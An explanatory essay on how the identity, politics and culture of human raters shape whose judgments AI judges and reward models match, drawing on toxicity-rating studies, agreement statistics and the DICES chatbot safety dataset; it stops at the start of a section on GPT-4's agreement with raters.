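# How raters' identity, politics and culture determine whose judgments AI judges match

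## How an AI judge is checked against people, and why it matters which people

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that labels, scores or compares texts in place of a person. Developers use AI judges to flag toxic comments, check whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and pick the better of two answers to a question. People used to do most of this work and still do some of it, but they are slow and expensive. Developers usually test whether a judge can replace people by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of texts. The people who supply those labels are called raters, or annotators in many papers, and all the raters for a dataset form its rater pool. A rater's race, politics or country can affect their labels, so a judge that agrees well with one pool may agree less well with another.

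*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of AI judging: pointwise, where the model scores one text at a time; pairwise, where it chooses between two; and listwise, where it assesses a longer list. Pairwise judging is popular because it can rank chatbots automatically and supply the feedback that trains them.

A reward model is a more specialised judge. It gives each answer a single number, and it learns to do so from people's choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected (sometimes another model does the marking). A collection of such choices is a preference dataset. Training then adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible, on the assumption that the probability of a rater picking answer 1 over answer 2 is

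exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly, or have it write several answers and keep the top-scoring one. Either way, the raters' preferences end up steering the chatbot.

One test of a reward model is how often it scores the answer a person preferred above the alternative. *DualEval* (2026) ran this test on two reward models, leaving out ties. On 376 pairs of answers to general prompts, a proprietary model agreed with the human choice 74.2% of the time and a public one 59.6%, where chance is 50%. On mathematics the figures were 87.5% and 70.8%, probably in part because mathematics usually has a right answer that raters can agree on. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark around answers that are right or wrong on some stated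 criterion, because preferences are subjective. That approach works for arithmetic but doesn't help much with judging whether a joke is offensive.

### From ratings to an agreement figure

Labels such as "toxic" or "unsafe" have no answer key, so researchers collect several people's ratings of each text, reduce them to one reference label, often by majority vote, and report how often the judge matches it. Some compare whole distributions of ratings instead. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which reviews 132 publications on annotation quality, notes that researchers treat the majority label as a "silver label", in contrast to the "gold" labels that experts often supply. It also warns that agreement between raters is evidence only of consistency, since raters can all misread a concept in the same way.

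An AI judge's measured agreement with people can depend heavily on which human label is used as the reference. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites one study in which the same judge reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but 0.51 with the majority of experts.

Four measures turn up again and again:

- Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels coincide.
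- Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Zero means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.
- Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, use it because it copes with missing ratings and with ordered scales.
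- Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores. As *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out, a judge can have a perfect correlation with people and still be systematically harsher than they are.

Raw agreement is misleadingly high when one label dominates. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, the judge marked about 79% of facts as supported. A rater who answered "supported" every time without reading anything would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time. Chance agreement would also be 79%, so kappa would be zero. The study avoided this problem by sampling equal numbers of facts with each label for its human check. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found a similar gap in the human ratings for MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, where raw agreement between people was 0.827 but alpha was only 0.478.

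No AI judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves, so its agreement with raters is compared with the human ceiling, which is how well the raters agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a typical validation. Six raters each checked 30 chatbot responses for breaches of a rubric, with two raters checking each response. The judge matched the raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the raters matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). By this measure, the judge seems to agree with a rater nearly as often as another person would.

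An AI judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another should be measured in the same way before they are compared. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another, probably because the study compared the judge with the average of three ratings but compared the raters one against one. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so the judge's higher agreement is not evidence that it is better than a person.

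### Disagreement, identity and belief

Some disagreement between raters is error, such as a misclick or a misread instruction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes this as noise and reserves "signal" for disagreement that arises because a task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank calls legitimate differences "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. If two attentive raters read the same joke about immigrants and only one finds it offensive, clearer instructions won't settle the matter unless they dictate the answer.

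*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what a rater believes the correct label to be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether raters disagree because their beliefs differ or because of error. Going by the best available figures, error seems to explain the smaller part of the disagreement, at least for preferences between chatbot answers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases.

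Raters' identity (race, gender, age, education and country) and their beliefs (party, moral values and attitudes to race) might explain the rest. The two are correlated, but two women of the same age and race can vote differently, and a pool that matches the census on race and gender can still lean heavily towards one party. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for both. Pei and Jurgens found that demographic variables influence ratings of offensiveness, and Jiang and colleagues found that social and political attitudes affect labels for sexism and misogyny. A study that records only identity can attribute a difference to race or gender when it comes from beliefs. It can also find no difference between demographic groups while missing a large one between political camps.

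### The arithmetic of a mixed pool

Suppose researchers compare a judge with every individual rating in a pool and count the matches. The result is pooled agreement. Group agreement is the same count within one group of raters. Simple arithmetic connects the two:

pooled agreement = sum over groups of (group's share of the pool × group agreement)

"Share" here means share of the ratings, so a few prolific raters can outweigh many occasional ones.

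In an invented example, a judge agrees with raters in group A 85% of the time and with raters in group B 60% of the time. If A supplies 90% of the ratings, pooled agreement is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%. The same judge's pooled agreement would be 72.5% in a population split evenly between the groups.

The make-up of the pool can also affect which of two judges looks better. A rival judge with the figures reversed (60% with A, 85% with B) would score 62.5% in the lopsided pool, twenty points behind, although the two would tie in the evenly split population. Nor is it possible to calculate each group's score from the pooled score alone, since 82.5% could mean 82.5% for both groups, or about 91.7% for A and zero for B.

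The human ceiling has the same weakness. In a large pool that is 90% group A and 10% group B, about 81% of randomly drawn pairs of raters both come from A and only 1% both come from B. The ceiling therefore mostly measures how much members of group A agree with each other.

If the ratings are labeled by group, researchers can correct the mix by post-stratification, which means reweighting each group to its share of the population. In the example, that would lower the figure to 72.5%. This average would still hide B's 60%, so reporting each group's agreement separately seems better where there are enough raters.

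Often readers can do neither, because papers don't describe the pool. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported recruitment methods for 90.4% of tasks but raters' language proficiency for only 24.0%. Studies that used raters to evaluate models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. The people who coded 72 tasks by hand found no paper that reported its raters' political orientation.

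The formula is exact only for raw agreement with individual ratings. Kappa and alpha include a chance term that depends on how the whole pool uses the labels, so the pool's score isn't simply an average of the groups' scores, though the larger group still has more influence on it.

### What majority vote adds

Most reports compare the judge with a majority label rather than with individual ratings, which tilts the result further toward the larger group. The invented pool is 90% A. On a text where the two groups disagree and every rater sides with their own group, three raters drawn at random all come from A with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority therefore sides with A 97.2% of the time, so group B supplies 10% of the ratings but determines only 2.8% of the labels. Adding raters widens the gap, and with panels of five the majority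 sides with A 99.1% of the time.

Even the 2.8% of labels that follow B's judgment do little to represent B's view, because they depend on which texts happened to draw two or more B raters. Two nearly identical texts can therefore end up with opposite labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes the same inconsistency in majority-vote labels for hate speech.

The effect on the judge's score is easy to work out with one more assumption. Say the groups split on a quarter of all texts, and the judge sides with A on every one of them. (A quarter is the smallest share that could produce a 25-point gap between the groups.) The judge's agreement with each group stays at 85% and 60%, and the reported figure depends on the pool and on the reference label:

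| Group A's share of the pool | Agreement with individual ratings | Agreement with majority label of three | Split texts on which B's view becomes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 2.8% |

In the most lopsided pool the reported 84.3% is almost exactly the judge's agreement with group A alone.

A reward model produces much the same result as a majority vote. If 90% of the choices on a pair favour answer 1, the best-fitting scores put answer 1 ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points. The size of the lead gives some information about the dissenting 10%, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep answer 1 every time.

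People disagree about how much this matters. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that majority voting treats disagreement as noise when it often reflects real differences between people. Omar and colleagues defend using a single label per text for most purposes, because training or scoring a model requires one target, so what matters is the signal that raters share. This argument is good when raters differ mainly through carelessness, because voting cancels careless mistakes, but weaker when the pool contains groups with different views. Omar and colleagues simulated such pools and applied their test of whether a judge can replace a rater, which is one of the "alternative annotator" tests. Judges that followed the larger group often passed, but those that followed a heavily outnumbered group rarely did.

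Real groups don't split as cleanly as A and B. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well individual raters agreed with the majority label in three existing datasets. For the label "disgust", kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters, so the majority label poorly reflected the judgments of about a third of them. The differences between social groups were much smaller. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37. The gap was statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, so raters of the same race differed from one another far more than the two averages did. Gaps by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

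Differences in the texts that raters saw could also produce an apparent gap between groups. Each rater labelled only about forty of the 14,071 texts, and some may have been given harder ones. The comparison also covers only groups with at least 50 raters. The pool included two Middle Eastern raters and four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander raters, too few to estimate how well the majority label reflects their views.

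## Toxicity labels and raters' racial and political attitudes

When people judge racist posts, their beliefs about race predict their labels much better than their own race does. The main evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which asked Americans to rate social media posts and answer questions about their politics and values. The study then checked whose ratings best matched the scores of Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that was used as an AI judge years before language models replaced it in that role.

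### Two studies of the same question

In the first study, 641 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, each rated the same 15 posts. Workers on the site are mostly White and lean liberal, so the researchers used a screening survey to find more Black and conservative raters. The final pool was 85% White and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative. There were five posts of each kind:

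- Anti-Black posts expressed prejudice without swearing. In one, the writer dislikes Black doctors and calls this a preference.
- Posts in African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans, contained neither prejudice nor swearing.
- Vulgar posts contained swearwords but no slurs. One complains about mosquito bites.

Raters scored each post for how offensive and how racist it was. The researchers did not define either word, because they wanted the raters' own opinions.

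The raters then filled in seven attitude scales. On the 1986 Modern Racism Scale, which measures racist beliefs, they rated how far they agreed with five statements, one of which is that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The other six scales covered support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism (duty, custom and respect for elders), language purism (attachment to correct grammar and spelling), empathy and altruism.

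The second study was closer to the way developers usually build a dataset. In it, 173 raters judged 571 posts, with six raters per post: two White liberals, two White conservatives and two Black raters. It reduced each attitude scale to a single question. The anti-Black posts and those in African American English could also contain swearing or slurs, which makes the results harder to interpret but more realistic.

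### Effects by kind of post

These are the correlations between raters' attitudes and their average ratings in the 641-rater study. A dash means no significant association.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Vulgar posts, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
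| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance in how offensive raters found the anti-Black posts, and politics for about 14%, based on squared correlations. On the same scale, gender accounts for roughly 2.5% and race for roughly 1%. The figure for race is low partly because the pool had few Black raters, but the same gap in an evenly split pool would still account for only about 2%. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, and there was no significant gap in how racist the two groups found them.

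Racist beliefs and conservative politics are strongly correlated in this pool (0.70), so either one could explain the other's link to the ratings. The published correlations allow a rough estimate of their separate links. Among raters with the same politics, racist beliefs would still have a correlation of about −0.41 with racism ratings of anti-Black posts. Among raters with the same level of racist beliefs, conservative politics would have a correlation of only about −0.06 with those ratings. So conservatives seem to have rated these posts as less racist mainly because more of them held the beliefs on the scale.

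This result is somewhat circular, though. One of the anti-Black posts complains that White people don't get government benefits for being White, and one of the scale's statements is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. A rater who agrees with the statement probably has some sympathy with the post, so the correlation may partly measure the same opinion twice. Attitude scales less closely related to the posts would probably predict toxicity ratings less well.

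The effects on the other two kinds of post were far smaller and in the opposite direction. Conservatives found vulgar posts somewhat more offensive, but politics accounted for only about 3% of the variance. For posts in African American English, racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variance in racism ratings and had no significant association with offensiveness ratings.

In the second study, raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but raters' politics no longer made a significant difference to their ratings of those posts. Conservatives did, however, rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The link between racist beliefs and rating these posts as offensive fell just short of significance. The evidence linking racist beliefs to harshness towards African American English is much weaker than the evidence linking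 them to leniency towards anti-Black posts, although Sap and colleagues present both as results of those beliefs. A rater's race made no significant difference to ratings of any kind of post in the second study.

Balancing a rater pool by race would do little to balance it by belief, because the correlation between being Black and holding racist beliefs was only −0.19 in the first study. Sap and colleagues note that the builders of several hate speech datasets selected raters directly for their liberal views.

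### Perspective as an early AI judge

Perspective launched in 2017 and gave any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter toxic text out of training data in 29.

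Sap and colleagues tested whose judgments Perspective matched by collecting its scores for the 571 posts in their second study. For each attitude, they split the raters at the mean into a high and a low group and measured the correlation between Perspective's scores and each group's ratings. They then tested whether the two correlations differed. This method measures group agreement by correlation instead of by counting matches.

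On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of raters low in them, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.22 higher for women than for men. It was also higher for language purists (by 0.14) and traditionalists (by 0.10) than for other raters. The correlation was 0.08 higher for White raters than for Black raters, but this difference also missed the threshold (p = 0.07).

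The main result about racist beliefs is weak. The test involved 80 comparisons, of which about four would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. Thirteen did, so some effect is probably real, but none of the thirteen concerned anti-Black posts. The gap on anti-Black posts could also be an artefact, because raters low in racist beliefs may have rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, leaving too little variation for a strong correlation.

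Sap and colleagues also conclude that Perspective underestimated the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as raters with strong racist beliefs did. But their evidence is a correlation, which can't show that Perspective's scores are too low overall, and they describe the exercise as a pilot.

Nobody can now properly repeat this analysis, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. The effects of retraining could be large. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but these can't be used to recover the scores the 2021 version would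 have given. Jigsaw also never documented who its raters were, so even a firm finding about whose views Perspective matched could not be traced back to the people who labelled its training data.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a later and broader audit, reached a compatible conclusion about identity. It compared several datasets and models, including Perspective and GPT-4, with the judgments of 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries. The datasets and models mostly matched Western, White, college-educated and younger people best. The audit grouped volunteers by demographics, not attitudes, so it doesn't settle the question about racist beliefs.

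### Three pools, the same comments

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments were sampled from those mentioning African Americans, a third from those mentioning LGBTQ people, and a third from those mentioning neither.

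The table gives the odds that the control pool applied a label, relative to each of the other pools. A value below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control relative to LGBTQ pool | Control relative to African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
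| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The largest gap is for threats. If African American raters labeled 10% of comments as threats, the control pool would label about 7.4% as threats. With 382,500 ratings, even very small gaps reach statistical significance.

Rater pools with similar overall averages could still disagree widely about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from that of the African American pool by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. The gaps went in both directions. All five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters labelled as toxic a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. Four of the five control raters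 and none of the LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that complained about anti-gay bigotry.

It is hard to know how much of that 12% reflects identity. An average of five ratings is noisy, so two pools drawn from the same population would also differ by a point on some comments. The study had no second control pool to show how many. The most striking examples came from 100 comments with large gaps that the researchers picked out for closer reading, and differences due to chance would also be concentrated in that group.

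Goyal and colleagues report that 71% of the comments with large gaps mention an identity group, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. This suggests that identity matters, but 71% is not far above the average, because about two-thirds of all the comments came from the two samples chosen for mentioning one of the groups.

They also compared Perspective's scores with the share of each pool that called a comment toxic, and found that the scores were usually closer to the control pool's share. Of the 12 comments they print, Perspective's score is closer to the control pool on eight, closer to the African American or LGBTQ pool on three, and equally far from both on one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comments are hand-picked and a Perspective score was never meant to equal a share of raters.

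The choice of pool did affect the models that the researchers trained on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a standard hate speech test, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels ranked a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control model and 71% for the model trained on African American raters' labels. On a test set from the same news comments, the order reversed, and the three models scored 87%, 90% and 91% respectively. Which pool's labels produced the best judge therefore depends on the test, and other raters had labelled both tests.

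More recent work suggests that the direction of the gap between outsiders' and group members' ratings depends on which group the content targets. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A study that pooled all the target groups could easily find no overall difference.

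### Do beliefs predict labels better than identity?

Later studies mostly agree that identity alone is a poor predictor. They are less clear about whether beliefs are a good one.

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis et al., 2024), 43 British raters relabeled texts from two sexism datasets. Raters who scored high on acceptance of social hierarchies, or on resentment of feminism, were less likely to call a text sexist, while those who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to. Men applied the label more than women, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02), so these results need a larger replication.

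The authoritarianism result suggests that right-leaning raters are not always more lenient. In the first phase of *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), right-leaning workers tagged 41.5% of tweets as misogynistic hate speech, while left-leaning workers tagged 28.9%. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives were more lenient towards anti-Black posts in particular, but harsher towards vulgar ones.

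There is also some evidence that raters' identity adds little to predictions of their toxicity scores once researchers know what they think. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted individual raters' scores. Demographics guessed from survey answers worked about as well as real ones, which suggests that the answers already contained most of the useful information.

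In the strictest test, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with a model that gives every rater and every text its own baseline. Without a baseline for each rater, a few habitually harsh raters can make their whole group look harsher. In two of the datasets, no demographic or attitudinal characteristic of the raters predicted ratings by itself. One of these was the dataset in which *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had found differences in offensiveness ratings by race.

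In the third dataset, the only characteristic that was predictive by itself in both halves of the rater pool was how much raters cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm. In the fourth, the consistent predictors were raters' opinions of the specific comment, such as whether a site should remove it, and asking for those opinions is close to asking for the label again.

The effects that survived were combinations of traits. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so neither age nor politics showed much effect alone. Maurer and colleagues also found an artefact. Hindu raters appeared lenient towards texts full of slang and misspellings, apparently because more of them had happened to receive such texts, which they tended to rate as not hateful. The method deliberately discards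 small or uncertain effects, so it may have discarded some real ones.

Raters' identity and beliefs together explain little of the variance in their ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated the share for ten datasets and got between 0.5% and 10.6%. For the second study by Sap and colleagues, they found that demographics and attitudes explained 4.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Differences between the texts explained about 57%, and the remaining 39% or so was unexplained. By contrast, similar information about voters explained 72% of the variance in answers to a survey question about the 2012 presidential vote.

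The 4.5% is much smaller than the 26% that racist beliefs alone accounted for in the first study, partly because that study averaged each rater's scores over five similar posts, which reduces noise. Hu and Collier's calculation also assumes that a belief shifts ratings by the same amount on every text. If raters with racist beliefs are lenient towards anti-Black posts and harsh towards African American English, the two effects partly cancel. The overall figure can therefore be small even when the effect on one kind of post is large, and a judge that looks neutral across a mixed test set could still match one group of raters more closely on the racist posts in it.

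### Would a clearer definition remove the differences?

One could object that raters differ because "toxic" is vague, and that proper instructions would fix this. Sap and colleagues asked raters for their personal opinions, so their results are especially open to this objection.

The best evidence for the objection is an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 among raters who said whether they personally found a post hateful, 0.15 among those given a one-sentence definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. Instructions can therefore remove most disagreement, but a short definition doesn't seem to be enough.

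Trained raters with long guidelines also agree well on a larger scale. In *HateDay* (2024), teams of three labelled random tweets from several languages and countries, and all three agreed 93.4% of the time. But most random tweets contain nothing hateful, so this raw figure overstates how well the raters agree on what is hateful.

The raters in the study by Goyal and colleagues, however, did have definitions, and had scored at least 75% on a screening test that explained their mistakes. The rater pools still differed, but only slightly. This tests the objection only partly, because the screening questions left out ambiguous examples about African Americans and LGBTQ people, the cases where guidance would have mattered most. Jiang and colleagues gave their raters the relevant parts of the original guidelines, and found almost no agreement among them and clear effects of their attitudes. Guidelines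 probably work only when raters have learned and apply them.

Röttger and colleagues didn't compare raters by race or belief, so their experiment can't show whether the disagreement that remained under detailed guidelines was related to either. They expect some subjectivity to persist, since no guidelines cover every case.

Guidelines also leave open whose view they should contain. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) includes a prompt telling the labeller to treat slurs as hate speech whether or not the person addressed belongs to the targeted group. A slur used between two friends in that group would then consistently be labelled hate speech, and many members of the group might think that wrong. Röttger and colleagues accept that detailed guidelines encode one belief, but argue that writing it down at least lets people see and challenge it. This seems right for a platform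 enforcing its own rules. But when a judge matches raters trained on those rules, the match shows agreement with the rules, not necessarily with people in general.

A published definition of toxicity may not match how comments were labelled. Perspective defined toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, its labelling scheme counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Newer open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the definition from a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful.

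An experiment that gave detailed guidelines to raters with known attitudes would answer the objection more directly. Existing datasets are a poor substitute because few record what their raters believe. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report no rater demographics and only three report political leanings.

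## Chatbot safety ratings from a diverse panel: the DICES dataset

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), released in 2023 by a team mostly at Google, has at least 60 ratings for every chatbot conversation and records raters' gender, age group and race. Most datasets of safety labels have only a few ratings per text, too few to compare groups of raters on the same material. In DICES, groups of raters seem to differ, mainly by race and gender in combination. Whether AI judges match some of those groups better than others is much less certain, because each group contains so few people.

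### How the dataset was built

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into giving an unsafe answer. They recruited a separate pool of paid raters for each sample.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
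| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Conversations per rater | Some | All |

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 57 were women and 47 were men; 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latinx, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Almost half were from Generation Z. This balance makes it easier to compare groups, but the panel doesn't match the US population, which is majority White.

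Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. The safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements. A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall label "unsafe". With no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the label was "unsure". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the overall labels were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

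This rule makes the overall label sensitive to mistakes. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, would label about 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Some of the disagreement in DICES may therefore come from how the rule combines the answers.

Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, the experts' label was unsafe and the majority's was safe, and on the other 4% it was the reverse. A judge that always matched the experts would therefore match the panel's majority 66% of the time. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares the two sets of labels in more detail and traces the disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to people's reasons for their ratings.

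### Why every rater judged every conversation

Every group in DICES-350 rated the same 350 conversations, so a group can't look lenient just because its members happened to see milder texts, as the Hindu raters in Maurer and colleagues' analysis apparently did.

The design also allows a permutation test, a simple way to check whether a group difference is real. Researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters thousands of times, leaving the ratings unchanged, and count how often a random group of the same size differs from the rest by at least as much as the real group does. Both of the main analyses below that compare groups within DICES-350 use this test.

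The complete design doesn't make up for the small number of raters. DICES-350 has 36,400 usable overall ratings, but they come from 104 people, only nine of whom are White men. Having those nine men rate more conversations would better show what they think, but would reveal little about other White men.

### Which groups differed

In one conversation, the user says "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters labelled the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching is an obvious explanation for the gap, but the team chose this example because it was striking. With groups this small, a gap this wide would probably appear by chance in a few of the 350 conversations.

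In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between groups across the whole of DICES-350. They measured how well the members of each group agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), then divided the result by a matching figure for agreement between the group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group has a shared view that outsiders don't fully share.

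Neither gender nor age produced a significant result alone. Among racial groups, Latinx raters had a ratio of 1.14, and White raters agreed less than expected with everyone else. The larger differences appeared in combinations of race and gender:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latinx women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
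| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with roughly two to one for the whole panel. Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with one another, as did White women, so it would be a mistake to speak of "the Asian women's view" of these conversations.

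Most of these results are tentative. Prabhakaran and colleagues found more significant results than chance would explain, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests: the ratio for White men and the level of agreement between Latinx women and other raters. The ranking also depends on the measure. White raters as a whole have a low alpha, but when Aroyo and colleagues counted how many members of each racial group chose the group's most popular label, White raters agreed significantly more than other groups. This is probably because White raters often chose "safe", which produces many matching labels, but matches on a very common label do little to raise alpha.

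Homan and colleagues took a different approach, combining both parts of DICES for a total of 252 raters. They fitted a statistical model that gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, then estimated the additional effect of demographics. Race and gender again had little clear effect separately. When the two were combined, East Asian women's odds of rating a conversation unsafe were about half those of White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to rate one unsafe. The South Asian result could reflect country, though, because most of the South Asian raters probably lived in India and the model doesn't account for where raters live.

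Other findings in the paper are weaker. The ten Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to severe content. Their estimated chance of labelling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. But ten people are too few to generalise from. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but it describes older raters as more likely to choose "unsafe" in one passage and younger raters as more likely to do so in another. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their models that included combinations of traits predicted ratings about as well as those that did not.

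*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tries to explain why raters differ. It fits a separate model to each DICES rater's labels to infer what that person treats as unsafe. It reports that demographic groups differ systematically in their safety priorities, and that a majority vote would suppress some views. This approach is possible only because each rater labelled so many conversations.

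### How GPT-4 compared with the raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) reported the first well-known test of AI judges on DICES-350. The models it tested are long out of date, but it is still a good example of how to compare a judge with people, and of how little a small panel can reveal about groups.

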